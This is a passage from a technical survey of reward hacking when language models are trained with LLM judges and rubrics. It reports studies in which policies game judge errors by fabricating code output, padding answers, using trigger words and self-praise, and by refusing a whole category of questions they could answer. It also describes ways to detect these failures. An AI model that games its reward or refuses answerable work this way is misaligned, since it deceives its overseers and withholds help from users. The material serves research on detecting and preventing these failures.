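The systematic false rejects did almost no damage because the policy switched to another format, but the systematic false accepts did far more. When "Certainly" triggered false accepts, the policy opened its responses with that word and then reasoned mostly correctly, but it had no further incentive to improve. When "python" triggered them, the policy wrote code and made up its output, so it unlearned how to do the sum.

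Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the usual quality of responses that contain the trigger. They trained about 60 more policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases that were common at the start of training and typical of worse responses tended to cause collapse. Phrases typical of better responses led to a plateau. Rare phrases typical of worse responses mostly disappeared, because the correct part of the reward discouraged them.

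The initial error rate predicted the outcome of training poorly. A reward that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse policies, probably because they learned to aim too high or too low. The policy didn't exploit the "python" error when it occurred only half the time, so a judge that repeats its mistakes on every call is easier to exploit.

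### Doubts about a whole kind of question

False rejects are more harmful when the policy can't avoid them by changing its format. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for an answer it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

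Wrongly rewarding individual answers had little effect on other questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

Judging errors spread much further when they are concentrated in one category of question. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve of the 750 training questions that asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia, but a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When Yue and Vance blocked that reply, it got 94% of them right, so it had kept most of the knowledge.

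To isolate the cause, the researchers copied another judge's verdicts and changed only the twelve on answers about former capitals. The trained Llama model refused 31% of new questions on this topic when the grader rejected none of the twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because most of the judges also tended to reject these answers.

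Twelve verdicts cover only 1.6% of the training questions, so they would barely affect an overall kappa. The policy's accuracy and total number of refusals didn't reveal the problem either. A rubric judge that rejects correct advice about one illness could have a similar effect, though a policy that can't earn credit by abstaining might give vague answers instead.

### A weak and a strong rubric judge

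In those experiments, researchers chose the errors or knew the right answers. Mahmoud and colleagues instead studied errors that real judges make on real rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B four times with the same settings, on medical or science prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Their reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

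They measured how much of the judge's new credit was undeserved. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and let $U_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k U_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

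where the sums cover every criterion of every prompt. A rate of 0.39 means that the whole panel rejects 39% of the newly credited weight. Because a single panel member's approval is enough to keep a credit out of the numerator, the measure is conservative.

| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
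| False accepts, share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Macro-F1 with human experts | 0.763 | 0.802 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge can have an exploitation rate of 39% despite 83% agreement with the panel because most of that agreement is on criteria that the responses fail. The panel gave the untrained model about a quarter of the available medical reward. If a quarter of the criteria were met, 100 verdicts by the weak judge would include about 18 deserved credits and 10 undeserved ones, so more than a third of its credits would have been wrong before training began. The same calculation for the strong judge gives 18%, which is within the range observed during training.

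The weak judge's reward kept rising throughout the medical run, but the panel's reward for the same responses rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The policy's HealthBench score similarly rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293, then fell to 0.277. Training with the strong judge gave a final HealthBench score of 0.316. Exploitation under the weak judge rose by the same amount, about 25 percentage points, in policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

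Random changes in the judge's verdicts may explain part of that rise. Once a policy stops improving, it deserves few new credits, so these changes account for a larger share of the new credits it receives. But random changes wouldn't keep raising the judge's average reward while the panel's stayed flat, so the gap between the two rewards is better evidence of exploitation than the rate is.

The two judges' macro-F1 against human experts differed by only 0.04 in medicine and 0.06 in science, so comparing them with experts would have given little warning. The strong judge also agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits counted as exploitation in its runs may be the panel's mistakes.

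### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 undeserved credits in the four runs, grouped the explanations into types, and used a smaller model to sort the cases.

| Type of error | Share | Example for the fever prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for urgent care and a reason, but the response gives no reason |
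| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The response mentions the baby's age, and the judge assumes it explained why age matters |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The response says to "watch the baby closely", and the judge counts this as a list of danger signs |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. An audit before training could therefore identify the types of error that will matter later, but not how common they will become. Splitting the compound criteria discussed earlier should help with any judge.

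### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal, the self-internalization gap, that requires no judge:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each test prompt.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response with the rubric in its instructions.
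3. Calculate the same average without the rubric.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all the responses.

The gap is normally negative, because the policy assigns these responses a higher probability when it can see the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without the rubric as with it.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no indication that the weak-judge runs should stop. The gap doesn't show which criteria the judge gets wrong, and it can't reveal a bad rubric because it measures progress towards that rubric.

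### A failure that a better judge doesn't cure

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical responses with those of the policy trained with the strong judge. The three models on the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

On seven-point scales, the judges without rubrics rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02. The average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

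The likely cause is that the rubrics gave little weight to avoiding errors. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy can earn more credit for what it includes by writing more, but each extra claim could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found correlations that fit this explanation but didn't test it by changing the rubrics.

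This is a failure of validity, like the missing criterion on medicines in the fever rubric, so closer agreement among judges wouldn't fix it. In medicine, overall quality still fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 with the weak one. The policy's HealthBench score also rose during this run, so testing it on another set of rubrics wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The judges without rubrics weren't neutral either, because their instructions made conciseness one of five qualities to rate and told them to mark down long lists that contain errors. No physicians repeated the comparison, but the fall in appropriateness under a weighted sum, described in the previous section, fits the same pattern and involved criteria that physicians wrote.

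### Planted preferences

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell when a policy starts exploiting a judge's biases, because nobody knows all of them in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed with a known bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scores the response normally, and a second adds a bonus if the response has a chosen superficial feature, such as self-praise or a particular layout. The policy trains on the sum of the two scores, and the researchers track each score separately.

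The policy learned to exploit the planted preference in six of eight runs. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier when the feature already correlated with good responses. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that policies also pick up triggers typical of better responses. The other two runs might have shown exploitation with more training, so seeing none early in a run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

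On HealthBench, the policies that had exploited a preference scored 3 to 11 points lower than a policy trained without a planted preference. Scores on some general benchmarks hardly fell, perhaps because the judges for those benchmarks rewarded the same features.

### Checking a training run with a second judge

Rao and Callison-Burch's training run shows how hard it is to confirm a small gain. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 320 prompts that test whether a model follows complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Every five steps, they scored the model on 81 other prompts. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, the best of ten checkpoints, and responses became a third shorter.

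The same 81 prompts were used to choose the checkpoint and measure the gain, so the measured gain is probably somewhat too high. The second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, measured a gain of 0.023 (p = 0.243), but on newly written responses, so the difference between the two gains could come from the judge, the responses or both. Having both judges score the same responses from both versions of the policy would separate these effects.

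The check also used too few prompts. It would have needed about 460, nearly six times as many as it used, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one the second judge measured.

### Rechecking the judge at successive checkpoints

Developers often test a policy on new prompts but keep the same judge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) relies mainly on this kind of check and acknowledges that it has no measurements of agreement with people or other judges. Testing on new prompts can show whether the policy has memorised the training prompts, but not whether it has learned to exploit the judge, because the judge makes the same errors on the new prompts.

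Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false accepts and false rejects on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Checks in between are also worthwhile, since the panel's reward in the weak-judge medical run peaked about halfway through. A full check would go like this:

1. At regular intervals, have the current policy write several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts that it doesn't train on.
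2. Draw one random sample of verdicts to estimate the error rates, and a second sample from newly credited criteria to see what training is currently rewarding.
3. Mix responses from different checkpoints and give them to experts who don't know the checkpoint or the judge's verdict. Otherwise a change in the experts' standards could look like a change in the judge.
4. Calculate both error rates for each checkpoint, then break them down by topic, type of criterion and length of response.
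5. Have experts compare the original and current policies' responses without the rubric, to look for losses that no criterion covers.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) includes a check with this kind of blinding. Three people rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance, was 0.786 for the judge and 0.807 for the people. But these figures pool all the training steps, so they could be high even if the judge got worse late in training.

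Experts would have to find about 200 unmet criteria at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-accept rate from 10% to 20%. With 7.5 criteria per response, half of them unmet, they would have to mark at least 53 responses per checkpoint, and more if errors cluster within responses. Breaking the results down by topic would require an even larger sample.

Other judges can mark far more responses than experts, but they can't entirely replace experts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to write responses that also misled other strong judges.

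If the training judge's reward rises while the experts' marks stay flat, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the judge or the rubric. Using a more accurate judge for some of the training steps may also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct reward on every tenth step, the policies that had plateaued mostly recovered. Preventing collapse required the correct reward on every second step, and in most cases the policy kept the behavior that triggered the judging error. A developer should therefore check for that behavior even after the scores recover.
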